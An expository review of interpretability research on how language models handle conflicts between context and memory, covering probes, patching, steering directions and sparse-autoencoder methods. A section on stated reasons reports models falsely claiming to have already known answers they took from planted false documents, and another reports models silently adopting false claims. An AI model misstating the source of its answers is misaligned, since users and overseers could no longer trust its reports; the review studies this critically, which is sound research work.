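A model may answer "London" to the Poland question without mentioning the contradiction for several reasons. Its internal values may not distinguish the false sentence from a true one. They may distinguish the two without any later component responding to the difference. Or later components may respond, but the reply may still not mention the conflict. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that the conflict leaves an internal trace, that the trace affects which answer the model gives, and that the reply tells the user about the conflict.

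### How a linear probe works

Researchers usually look for a trace with a linear probe. They run the model on many prompts with a conflict and many without one, and save the vector x at one layer and position, such as the end of "A:". They then fit a list of weights w and a number b so that

P(conflict) = σ(w · x + b)

is close to 1 for the prompts with a conflict and close to 0 for the others. Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The language model itself does not change.

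The researchers test the probe on prompts they left out of its training. Accuracy is the share of these prompts it labels correctly, which means little unless compared with the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. AUC avoids that problem because guessing gives 50% regardless of how common each label is.

A high probe score shows that the two groups of vectors differ consistently, but the difference may have nothing to do with memory. If every conflicting prompt contains an edited passage, the probe may only be detecting edited text. One check is to train a second classifier on the prompt's text alone and compare its accuracy with the probe's. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) calls this the control that probing studies most often omit. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted which capabilities a request called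 for with 94% accuracy, but a classifier that only counted words reached 83%. On requests with misleading wording, the probes scored 60% and the word-count classifier 39%.

Even if a probe outperforms a text-only baseline, the model may not use the information the probe detects. The vector has thousands of dimensions, and later components may not use the direction the probe relies on. Researchers can test this by shifting the vector along that direction and checking whether the answer changes, with shifts of the same size in random directions as a control. If only shifts along the probe's direction change the answer, later components respond to something along that direction.

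### Conflicts between context and memory

In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) trained such probes on Llama 3 8B. Half of their prompts paired a question with a passage that contradicted the model's remembered answer, and half with a passage that supported it. They read the vector at the last position of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe's accuracy was no better than chance in the early layers, began to rise at about layer 8, peaked at about 90% around layer 14, and then fell slightly.

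They also split the conflicting prompts by the answer that the model went on to give. Between layers 20 and 30, the residual stream was more uneven before a context answer than before a remembered one, with more of its total size in a few of its numbers. A probe that predicted which source the model would use improved until layer 16. Since the conflict probe had already peaked by then, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model detects a conflict first and chooses a source afterwards. (SpARE, their method for switching a model between sources, grew out of this study.)

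A gap of two layers is weak evidence for that order. The two probes learned different labels from different prompts, and the layer where a probe performs best is not necessarily the layer where the model computes the property. The groups with uneven and even vectors also contain different questions, so the difference between the groups may partly reflect how well the model learned each subject.

It is also unclear whether the conflict probe detects a conflict with the model's memory or just a name that doesn't fit its passage. The main results are for NQ-Swap, where the contradicting passages contain a substituted name, and they include no text-only classifier that could rule out the second explanation. The low scores in early layers don't rule it out either, because attention may need several layers to bring any information about the passage to the last position.

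The probes that Brink, Boer and Ulmer trained on single-source prompts identify whether an answer came from memory or context, not whether the two conflict. They still outperformed an earlier probe that Tighidet and colleagues designed for conflicts when both were tested on conflicting prompts. The probes were 92% to 99% accurate on two existing sets of questions. They worked best at the end of the name that the model had just written, but their F1 score was already 0.92 to 0.93 at the first generated token. A model's error rate rose by up to 70% when it drew on the wrong source for the prompt, though answers from the right source could also be wrong.

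### Conflicts when writing code

If conflict leaves the same trace in a model across tasks, a probe trained to detect it on one kind of task should work on another. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell et al., 2025) tested this on three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each model solved a Python problem, then received the problem again with a false statement that Python had removed a function or operator used in the model's solution, or had replaced a function with a renamed copy.

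The models mostly ignored these statements. The 8B model kept using a supposedly removed function 83% of the time, and the 1B model 95% of the time. The larger model followed the prompt more often than the smaller one here, but far less often on capitals. After a plain false statement about a capital, the 8B model gave the context answer 0.5% of the time, compared with 48% for the 1B model.

The table shows the accuracy of probes at selected layers of the 8B model. Half of the code prompts contained a conflict, so guessing would give 50% in the last two columns.

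| Layer | Trained and tested on questions | Trained and tested on code | Trained on questions, tested on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.4% | 96.1% | 50.0% |
| 18 | 96.7% | 100% | 56.5% |
| 19 | 97.3% | 100% | 63.1% |
| 20 | 97.5% | 100% | 80.7% |
| 21 | 97.7% | 100% | 72.7% |
| 22 | 98.2% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 31 | 99.4% | 100% | 50.0% |

The abstract's figure of up to 80.65% accuracy in detecting conflicts comes from a probe trained on questions and tested on code, at the best of the 32 layers. The perfect scores within code may reflect wording, because every conflicting prompt contains the phrase "has been deprecated". In the 3B model, the transferred probe fell to 28% at layer 23, so the direction that indicated a conflict in questions tended to indicate the opposite in code. Bae and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on cues specific to each task, and that a more general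 signal of conflict begins to appear as models grow. In the 8B model, four neighbouring layers scored above 50%, which supports this conclusion, but that is only one model.

They then shifted the residual stream along the probe's direction. With a direction learned from questions, the 8B model changed source as intended on 12.6% of code prompts (25.0% of attempts towards memory and 9.2% towards the prompt). Directions learned from code did no better, at 13.8% and 8.4% on the two sets of problems. The abstract describes 12.6% as an improvement over a random baseline, but the results table lists it as a plain success rate and includes no random directions. A larger shift might have changed more answers, but the direction from a perfectly accurate probe had little influence on the code the model wrote.

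### Conflicts between passages

Probes can also detect contradictions between two passages from a model's activations. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of its six types of conflict. Each conflicting prompt had a consistent version for comparison. For most types, the probes' AUC exceeded 85% in the middle to late layers.

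The study also asked whether conflicting prompts vary along a few directions or many. For each type and layer, the researchers stacked the vectors from all the prompts, subtracted the average, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the vectors varied most. The energy ratio is the share of the variation that lies in the ten strongest directions:

ER = (s₁² + … + s₁₀²) / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

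where s_i is the singular value for direction i. They subtracted the ratio for the consistent prompts from the ratio for the conflicting ones, so a positive difference means that the conflicting prompts varied along fewer directions.

| Type of conflict | Where the probe succeeded | Difference in energy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal (claims true at different times) | Earliest layers | Positive |
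| Ambiguity (different people or things with one name) | Earliest layers | Negative |
| Misinformation (a false claim among true ones) | Later layers | Near zero |
| Inferential (a contradiction that emerges through reasoning) | Later layers | Near zero |
| Granularity (answers at different levels of detail) | Early and late, less in between | Negative |
| Perspective (opposed opinions) | Peak in the middle layers, then a decline | Varied by layer |

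GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with a different design, showed a similar order of conflict types and similar differences in energy ratio. The researchers interpret the positive value for temporal conflicts as a sign that the model reduces the conflict to a sequence of events. But the ratio measures differences among the prompts in a group, so it doesn't show how the model represents any single conflict.

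The comparison prompts are also a problem because the researchers generally made them by deleting passages. The consistent versions were therefore shorter, and a probe could score well just by detecting the number of passages. Temporal conflicts average only 2.26 passages, so the consistent version probably often had just one, which might explain why these conflicts were so easy to detect. But length cannot explain all the results, because the probe stayed near chance on news articles that differed in emphasis without contradicting each other outright, even though the researchers had deleted passages there too. That result also suggests that the probes miss subtle conflicts.

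A strong trace of a conflict also doesn't ensure a correct answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered only 19.5% of the questions with temporal conflicts correctly, although these conflicts were among the easiest for the probe to detect.

### The first passage counts most

The order of the passages may be one reason for poor answers. The researchers ran Llama on each passage separately and averaged the resulting vectors to get a neutral reference point. When the model read all the passages together, its vector shifted from that point towards the first passage's vector. This happened at every layer, and in GPT-OSS-20B as well.

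To measure the effect on the reply, they used Shapley values, which divide credit among contributors who act together. Let v(S) be the average log-probability per token that a small separate model assigns to the reply when it sees only the passages in S. The credit for passage i is

φ_i = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S contains the passages that come before i in a given order. Suppose v is −3.0 with no passages, −2.0 with A, −2.5 with B and −1.8 with both. Passage A adds 1.0 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its credit is 0.85. B's credit is 0.35, and A therefore has 71% of the total.

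The table gives the first passage's share in the three tasks that asked for a balanced summary. The even share is a rough figure based on the average number of passages.

| Type of conflict | Even share | Llama, original order | Llama, shuffled | GPT-OSS-20B, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 34% | 69.0% | 59.0% | 55.2% |
| Granularity | 19% | 38.4% | 35.3% | 27.4% |
| Perspective | 22% | 35.0% | 47.4% | 46.5% |

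All seven tested models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, favoured the first passage. Whichever passage came first still had a high share after shuffling, which the study interprets as a preference for position over content. But the shares did change, so the content or original arrangement probably matters too. The measure agreed with human ratings of balance about as well as two people agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of about 0.5).

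Shifting Llama's residual stream back towards the neutral point made its summaries more balanced and raised its accuracy on temporal conflicts from 19.5% to 38.7%. In GPT-OSS-20B, that accuracy rose only from 63.2% to 64.1%. The shift used the direction from the analysis of order rather than the one the conflict probe learned, so it gives no evidence about whether the model uses its trace of the conflict.

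### Whether models tell the user

In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested whether five current models mention a conflict without being asked. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The test used 86 exam questions in psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a language model expanded a wrong answer into a convincing document in the style of a social media post, an encyclopedia article or a research paper. One question describes a man with a stab wound who needs fluid drained from around his heart. The false document recommends draining the space around his lungs instead.

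In the first experiment, the models read a false article, answered the multiple-choice question and justified their choice in a few sentences. Luo and colleagues also included questions from two existing datasets. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged that only about a third of the justifications pointed out the conflict. The psychology articles misled the models most often and drew the fewest warnings. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in the justification, so a user who saw only the final text would miss some of the warnings. Claude mentioned it more often in the justification than in its reasoning.

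The second experiment put the documents into ordinary requests, either low-stakes (help with personal study notes) or high-stakes (an update to an emergency department's protocol). Higher stakes did not make the models much more likely to mention the conflict. GPT-5.4 tended to complete the task and correct the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often.

Plausibility mattered far more. The five models rated each document from 0 (impossible) to 3 (already true), and as the rating rose, the share of replies that flagged the conflict fell from nearly all to about 25%. Part of this link is expected, because a model that recognises a false claim will both rate it implausible and warn the user. The models also sometimes reported a conflict in documents written from the correct answer, though some of those documents may have contained errors.

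Luo and colleagues use the term "silent adoption" for cases in which a model follows the false document without registering a conflict. But they examined only the models' text, and a model that wrote nothing about the conflict might still have represented it in the residual stream.

### Whether the stated reasons name the real source

When a model explains its answer, it may be wrong about where the answer came from. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models 200 questions with false documents, counting versions with and without extended reasoning as separate models. Each model reasoned step by step, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and then answered.

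In 71 cases, a model followed the false document under one prompt and rejected it under another. Its reasoning in the two replies was nearly as similar (0.784) as when a model gave the same answer twice (0.817). Reasoning on unrelated questions scored 0.140. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described Tsutomu Seki in both replies as a Japanese astronomer who discovered a comet and taught guitar. In one reply it partly accepted the document's claim that he was a politician, and in the other it rejected the claim.

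This comparison gives little evidence about whether the reasoning named the source, because Jeripity Venkata removed the phrases that would name it, such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", before measuring similarity. The result does show that the facts a model recites are a poor guide to which source it followed, since GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed with its answer.

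A separate check looked for replies in which a model falsely claimed to have already known an answer it took from the document. It covered replies that repeated a false answer found only in the document, so any such claim had to be untrue. An automatic search flagged these claims in 3.6% of such replies from DeepSeek R1 and 15.2% of those from Llama 4 Maverick, with the other models in between. About 40% of the flagged replies were false alarms, so the true rates are lower (about 9% for Llama). In one genuine case, Llama supported a false document by inventing a village called The Hague in Nebraska.

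That check does not work when the document and the model's memory agree. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what determines a model's report in these cases too. They gave OLMo and Qwen3 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters a one-sentence document and a question, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or the model's own knowledge. After a document stating that Paris is the capital of France, the models answered "Paris" and attributed the answer to the document. After an irrelevant document, they gave the same answer but attributed it to their own knowledge.

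To find out what the report depends on, the researchers edited the model's cache. For every token and layer, the cache stores a key, which determines how much attention later tokens pay to that token, and a value, which holds the information they receive. All the edits came after the model had answered and before it heard the question about the source:

- Removing or replacing the document's entries never changed the report in the main test, although the model could quote the replacement document.
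- Replacing the entries for the question and answer with those from a run that had the same words but a different document changed every report to match the other run.
- In the two smaller models, shifting the values for the question and answer along a fitted direction reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports. Random shifts of the same size reversed at most 1.1%.

The report therefore depends on something the model stored while answering, not on rereading the document. To narrow this down, the researchers copied the question and answer entries from the other run but restored the original components along the fitted directions. The reports then changed in only 1.1% of cases in OLMo and none in Qwen3.

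The same value directions also affected the choice of answer. When Afendulev and colleagues applied them while the model was answering, 71% of OLMo's document-based answers and 51% of Qwen3's switched to memory, although the instructions said to use the document. Steering the other way switched 85% of OLMo's memory-based answers and 73% of Qwen3's to the document. Random shifts switched at most 4.1% of answers, except when steering OLMo towards the document (24%). These results are much stronger evidence that the models use these directions than a probe's accuracy would be.

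The experiment does not show that models' reports about the source of their answers are generally accurate. The researchers kept only runs in which the model had initially given the expected answer and report, and they used only one wording of the source question. The stored information may indicate only that a relevant document was available. If so, a model that recalled Paris from memory might still credit a document in the prompt that supported that answer.

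### What an internal detector could add

A detector that reads the residual stream does not depend on what the model writes, so a program could use one to warn the user about a conflict that the reply leaves out. It could also warn the user when a source probe's result contradicts a claim such as "I already knew this". Zhao and colleagues' probe detects a conflict before the model writes the first word of its answer, early enough for the program to ask the user which source to trust.

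A conflict detector would be most useful when a model repeats a plausible false document without comment. These experiments don't show whether a detector would work in that case, because Luo and colleagues did not examine the model's internal values. A detector will miss the conflict if those values contain no trace of it, including when the document contradicts a fact the model never learned.

False alarms would also be common if conflicts are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts contain a conflict, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of the prompts with a conflict and 90% of those without. It would catch 90 conflicts and raise 990 false alarms, so only about one warning in twelve would be real. Accuracy could fall further on a new kind of task, as it did when Bae and colleagues moved their probes from questions to code. Outside researchers cannot run such a detector on models whose internal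 values are private.

A conflict detector cannot show which source is right. It should respond the same way to a correct update and a planted falsehood, since both contradict the model's memory.

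## Directions and features that switch the model between sources

Afendulev and colleagues changed which source a model used by shifting stored vectors along a fitted direction, without singling out any head or neuron. A direction in the residual stream is a list of numbers with as many entries as the stored vector, scaled to length 1. The vector's value along that direction is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Many heads can each add a little to this value, and any later component can respond to the total. If this value determined whether the model answered London or Warsaw, a search that tests heads one at a time might miss it, because each head would contribute only a small part.

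In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for such a direction in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They first needed pairs of prompts that differed only in which source the model should use.

### Prompts that name the source

The controllable context sensitivity task adds an instruction to an ordinary conflict prompt. For example, the prompt starts with "The capital of France is London", followed by either "Only listen to the context" or "Ignore the context", and then the question. The right answer is London if the instruction is to listen and Paris if it is to ignore. Another version of the task replaces the instruction with "Context weight: 1" or "Context weight: 0".

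A model gets credit for a question only if it answers both versions correctly:

pair accuracy = pairs with both answers right / all pairs

A model that always repeated the context would be right on half the prompts but have a pair accuracy of 0.

In the main dataset, the context is a paragraph that a language model wrote to support a false claim, and the questions cover 23 kinds of fact. Two harder datasets test whether the skill generalizes. In one, the model must make an extra inference. For example, if London is the capital of France and Tunis is in the same country as London, then Tunis is in France. The other redefines numbers, so if the context says "5 = 9", the answer to (5 + 1)/2 based on the context is 5 instead of 3.

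Minder and colleagues fine-tuned the attention weights of the instruction-tuned models on 2,048 examples. The three fine-tuned models reached pair accuracies between 85% and 95%. The paper reports Llama's accuracy as about 90% in one place and 95% in another. With ten worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, Llama reached about 88%. The fine-tuned Llama did slightly worse on the questions that required an extra inference and much worse on arithmetic.

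### The layers where the instruction takes effect

The next step was activation patching on the outputs of whole attention blocks at the final position. Each of three sets of prompt pairs isolates one thing the model has to work out.

| What differs between the two prompts | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context" | False sentence and question |
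| The remembered answer | Question about France or Italy | False sentence and "Ignore the context" |
| The context answer | False sentence naming London or Rome | Question and "Only listen to the context" |

Testing every combination of layers would take far too long, so Minder and colleagues used a search that needs only a few runs per layer:

1. They patched the first layer, then the first two, and so on, until the other prompt's answer reached a probability of 0.88 somewhere in the network. To read these probabilities, they had the model itself translate its intermediate vectors into words, a technique called Patchscopes.
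2. They dropped layers from the start of this range for as long as the probability stayed that high.
3. If later layers lowered it again, they patched those layers too, until the other prompt's answer led by 0.3 at the output.

Patching layers 12 to 16 in Llama was enough to reverse the instruction's effect in both directions. The context answer had a low probability until after layer 24, so the earlier layers seem to carry the instruction's effect and not the answer. Changing either answer required patching layer 24. Minder and colleagues suggest this layer loads whichever answer the instruction calls for.

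The order is less clear for the remembered answer. According to the paper's appendix, attention in layers 13 to 18 contributes most to retrieving that answer. These layers overlap with those that carry the instruction, so for Warsaw the experiment does not cleanly separate choosing a source from retrieving the fact.

### One direction as a control knob

Minder and colleagues then looked for a single direction u in the residual stream after layer 16. The matrix P = u·uᵀ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along u, and I − P keeps everything else. With h for the vector at the end of one prompt and h_s for the vector at the end of its partner with the opposite instruction, the patch is

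h ← (I − P) · h + P · h_s

If the value along u is −4 after "Ignore the context" and +5 after "Only listen to the context", the patch changes −4 to +5 and leaves the other 4,095 dimensions unchanged. During training, the model's weights stayed fixed, and gradient descent adjusted u to make the partner's answer as likely as possible.

The second experiment needed neither a partner nor an instruction. The researchers removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value along u to a constant:

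h ← (I − P) · h + c · u

For Llama, c was set to 6 to favour the context and −6 to favour memory. The fine-tuned model had a pair accuracy of 83% when c replaced the written instruction, compared with 95% with the written instruction.

The same direction also worked in versions of Llama not fine-tuned on the task. The instruction-tuned model reached 73% without examples, well above its score with written instructions. The base model, which has had no post-training, outperformed the steered fine-tuned model when the prompt included ten examples, but scored 0% without them. Minder and colleagues attribute the 0% score to the base model not being trained to follow instructions, but they also gave it prompts in a chat format meant for post-trained models. In Mistral and Gemma, directions found in the same way also transferred from the fine-tuned model to the other versions.

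All the models were better at giving the context answer when the text stated it than when they had to infer it. The direction may therefore control copying more than it controls the use of context in general.

### A choice the model makes unprompted?

The transfer results are good evidence that fine-tuning did not create the mechanism, because a direction created by fine-tuning should have little effect in the original model. Minder and colleagues also compared different versions of Llama on prompts with instructions. Pair accuracy was higher in versions where the two instructions pushed the value along u further apart, with a correlation of 0.908. The correlation was above 0.87 in Mistral and Gemma.

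These results don't show that the value along u determines the answer in an ordinary conflict between memory and context. The Poland prompt contains no instruction, and the value might be near its midpoint whether the model answers London or Warsaw. The direction might represent compliance with an instruction about the context, and Minder and colleagues leave open whether it affects instruction-following more generally. The training procedure also rewards any direction that reverses the answer, so it would find an effective direction even if the model rarely used it.

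An experimenter could easily collect the missing evidence by running the unmodified model on thousands of capitals prompts without instructions, recording the value along u each time, and checking whether it predicts the answer. A strong link would mean that instructions act on a choice the model already makes without them. A weak link would mean that instructions cause the model to use the direction, and that something else, such as competition between attention heads, determines the answer when the prompt has no instructions.

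A similar split could explain an apparent disagreement with Jin and colleagues. On the instructed prompts, Llama behaves as if a switch set earlier determines which answer it loads. When Jin and colleagues pruned heads in GPT-2 XL, the remembered answer was nearly always available, as it would be if the two answers competed. Their prompts gave no instruction, and their model was much older and smaller.

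### The objection from dormant pathways

Any direction found by patching is also open to a technical doubt. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a patch can change a model's answer through a route that the model does not normally use.

Their example is a tiny network with three hidden values. For an input x, these values are x, 0 and x. The output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, which equals x. The first value varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, since it is always 0. The input therefore affects the output only through the third value.

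Patching a run on the input 1 with the value from a run on the input 5, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing the third value would have the same effect on the output, but this patch leaves the third value unchanged. Instead, it uses the difference between the inputs in the disconnected first value to activate the dormant second value.

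Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the names task about Mary and John. They learned one direction inside the feed-forward part of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. They checked each direction by removing the part that could not affect later computations and, separately, by replacing the whole vector. The table shows how far each patch reduced the correct name's logit lead over the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means the model favours the wrong name on average.

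| What the patch replaced | Inside the feed-forward layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The feed-forward direction lost most of its effect without the unread part, and replacing the whole vector slightly helped the model. The residual-stream direction passed both checks and was close to the direction that most affects which name the later copying heads attend to.

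In GPT-2 XL, patching one direction in a feed-forward layer could also make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared without the part of the direction that does not change the layer's output, so such a patch does not show that the layer stores the tower's location.

Makelov and colleagues consider misleading directions less likely in the residual stream, where Minder and colleagues' direction lies, because every earlier update at that position passes through it. The direction also passes a version of the whole-vector check, since replacing the entire residual stream after layer 16 reversed the instruction too. The gap between the two instructions' values doesn't rule out a misleading direction, because the disconnected part of such a direction would also produce a gap. A stricter check would remove any part of u that the heads in layer 24 cannot read and test whether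 the rest still switches the model between memory and context.

### Replies to the objection

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Their group includes the developers of the method that they and Makelov et al. both used to learn directions. They argue that a model's vectors naturally vary along directions that later components don't use, so a genuine direction can easily contain an unused part, and finding one is simply a discovery about the network.

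They support this with the tiny network. Its third value alone carries the input to the output, so the direction (0, 0, 1) should pass any reasonable check. Removing the direction's unread part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A patch along what remains moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the check seems to reject the right direction.

That calculation leaves the remaining part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, makes the output 5 again. This weakens Wu and colleagues' case, although they state that it would strengthen it. The rescaled check also gives 5 for the misleading direction, so this network is too simple to show whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels "dormant" and "disconnected" are artificial in this example, because choosing different axes for the hidden values would swap the directions' roles.

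Wu and colleagues also criticize the evidence from GPT-2. The patch inside the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything, since their own interventions on another task succeeded about 85% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component that closes half the gap between two names is important, because several components usually contribute. Neither argument much weakens the evidence for the knob in Llama, which reached 83% from a position in the residual stream.

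### Sparse autoencoders

Minder and colleagues had to train their direction for one purpose. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead supplies a large dictionary of directions, learned from ordinary text before anyone asks about conflicts. It first encodes the residual-stream vector h as a much longer list z, then decodes z back into an approximation ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc · (h − b) + b_enc)

ĥ = z₁ · f₁ + z₂ · f₂ + … + z_n · f_n + b

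Here the output of σ is never negative, and W_enc, b_enc and b are learned. Each f_i is a learned direction, called a feature, and z_i is its activation. The SAEs for Llama 3 8B have 131,072 features for a vector of 4,096 numbers. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping almost all the activations at zero, so only a few features represent each vector.

Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable property, whereas a neuron often responds to several unrelated ones. If so, the features active on the Poland prompt might include one for European capitals and another for copying from the text, and an experimenter could change the copying feature without changing the one for capitals.

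### SpARE: adding and removing features

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, used SAEs to build a method called SpARE. Unlike Minder and colleagues, they started from choices the model had made without an instruction:

1. They ran the model on questions with contradicting passages and sorted the runs by whether it gave the context answer or the remembered one. They saved the vector at the end of each prompt and encoded it with the SAE.
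2. For each feature, they calculated the mutual information between its activation and the answer. This is zero if the activation gives no clue to the source, and grows as the clue becomes more reliable. They kept only the highest-scoring features.
3. They labelled a feature as a context feature if its average activation was higher before context answers, and otherwise as a memory feature.

To steer towards memory, the method compares the current activation z_i with the feature's average in the matching group of runs. For context features with average C_i, it removes

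z_i⁻ = min(z_i, C_i)

and for memory features with average M_i, it adds

z_i⁺ = max(M_i − z_i, 0)

If a context feature is at 5 and its average is 3, SpARE removes 3. If a memory feature is at 1 and its average is 4, SpARE adds 3. The method turns these amounts back into directions and applies them to the original vector, multiplied by a strength α:

h ← h + α · (Σ z_i⁺ · f_i − Σ z_i⁻ · f_i)

Steering towards the context swaps the two groups. In Gemma 2 9B, the edit involved less than 0.05% of the features in six layers.

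The table gives results on NQ-Swap, which pairs questions with Wikipedia passages containing false names. Activation addition shifts the residual stream without an SAE. The worked-examples column gives results for prompts with examples that resolved a conflict in the desired way.

| Model and desired answer | Unsteered | Activation addition | Worked examples | SpARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, remembered | 26.6% | 37.9% | 43.7% | 47.5% |
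| Llama 2 7B, remembered | 22.2% | 31.4% | 31.7% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, remembered | 26.3% | 27.7% | 43.1% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, context | 42.7% | 51.9% | 73.4% | 77.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, context | 41.7% | 47.5% | 63.3% | 69.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, context | 46.0% | 46.9% | 70.2% | 73.8% |

SpARE did best in every row, but not always by much. Its 1-point lead over worked examples in Gemma is smaller than the variation between sets of examples. A much simpler method, which reuses a vector from runs with worked examples, brought Llama 2 to 86.9% context answers on a second dataset, Macnoise, against 87.3% for SpARE. Even with SpARE, no model gave the remembered answer more than half the time, although the researchers had chosen both datasets to contradict what the models knew.

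The edit had to both remove and add features. When Zhao and colleagues only removed features, the models gave neither answer, and when they only added features, the results were worse than without steering. The method worked best in the middle layers. For Llama 3 8B, they edited layers 13 to 16, almost the same range in which Minder and colleagues found the effect of the instruction in Llama 3.1. This is some evidence that the models use the same part of the network to choose with and without an instruction, though it does not show that they use the same direction.

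### Steering with fewer features

Mutual information measures correlation, and a feature can be active before the model answers from context without helping to produce that answer. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the context features in Gemma 2 9B one at a time. Most had little effect, but a few worked better alone than SpARE's whole set. In layer 30, the most useful feature ranked below many weak ones.

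Their method uses mutual information only to draw up a shortlist of ten context features per layer. It then looks at how these features affect one another:

1. It strengthens each feature alone on ten prompts and records the five features in each affected layer whose activations rise most.
2. It treats each of these effects as an arrow from one feature to another and ranks the features by how many arrows point to them. A feature that many others activate is likely to be a point where their effects converge.
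3. It tests the top-ranked features singly on 200 prompts. The layer with the most effective one becomes the key layer.
4. It steers with the top-ranked features in that layer and the layers before it.

This leaves between 8 and 15 features. The method only adds features, and Zhang and colleagues used it only to steer towards the context. They tested each model on prompts where it had given the remembered answer without steering, so the starting rate of context answers was close to zero. They also steered the models on prompts without a conflict, where unsteered accuracy was at least 99%.

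| Model and dataset | Context answers, SpARE | Context answers, key paths | No conflict, SpARE | No conflict, key paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, NQ-Swap | 68.8% | 72.8% | 88.2% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NQ-Swap | 48.8% | 50.7% | 84.5% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, NQ-Swap | 69.5% | 79.3% | 76.8% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, Macnoise | 55.7% | 63.8% | 82.8% | 95.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Macnoise | 54.3% | 58.5% | 82.0% | 96.7% |
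| Gemma 2 9B, Macnoise | 43.0% | 75.8% | 95.3% | 95.5% |

The reported improvement of 18% is relative, or about 10 percentage points. More than half of it comes from Gemma on Macnoise. SpARE's settings for Gemma skip layers 26 to 28, while the new method's key layer is 28, so part of that gain probably comes from a better choice of layers rather than from using fewer features. Without that result, the average gain is between 5 and 6 points.

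The reduction in side effects is more consistent. Accuracy on school mathematics still fell by up to 5 points, but in every case it fell less than with SpARE.

The two methods differed most on a third dataset, which contains complete false accounts instead of swapped names. Zhang and colleagues reused the features they had selected on the first two datasets. SpARE cut the two Llama models' scores from about 50% to between 11% and 22%, while the new method raised all the scores to about 60%. Many of the features SpARE had found by correlation may therefore have been specific to the prompts used to select them.

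Adding features worked in Zhang and colleagues' test, although it had failed in Zhao and colleagues' test, so adding SAE features does not always fail. However, Zhang and colleagues used high strengths, adding all the selected features at once, each at 0.9 to 1.5 times its largest recorded activation. Few ordinary prompts, if any, would put the model in that state.

### How far to trust the features

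An SAE's output ĥ only approximates h. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's vector with the edited reconstruction, accuracy fell almost to zero. SpARE therefore edits the original vector, which keeps whatever the SAE failed to capture and preserves the model's abilities. But the features still describe the vector incompletely, and some of what determines the choice between London and Warsaw may be in the part they miss.

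A small reconstruction error would not show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had found the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built artificial data from known features. Three of the four types of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs in which they had made either the feature directions or the pattern of activations partly random. The partly random SAEs scored almost as well.

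| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features are | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting properties of the text from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's behaviour by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row matters most for SpARE and the key-path method. A search over more than 100,000 directions may find some that push the model towards the context even if training has not shaped them into meaningful units. Running the same selection procedure on a partly random SAE would test this. If it steered equally well, the effect would be due to the selection procedure and the size of the dictionary.

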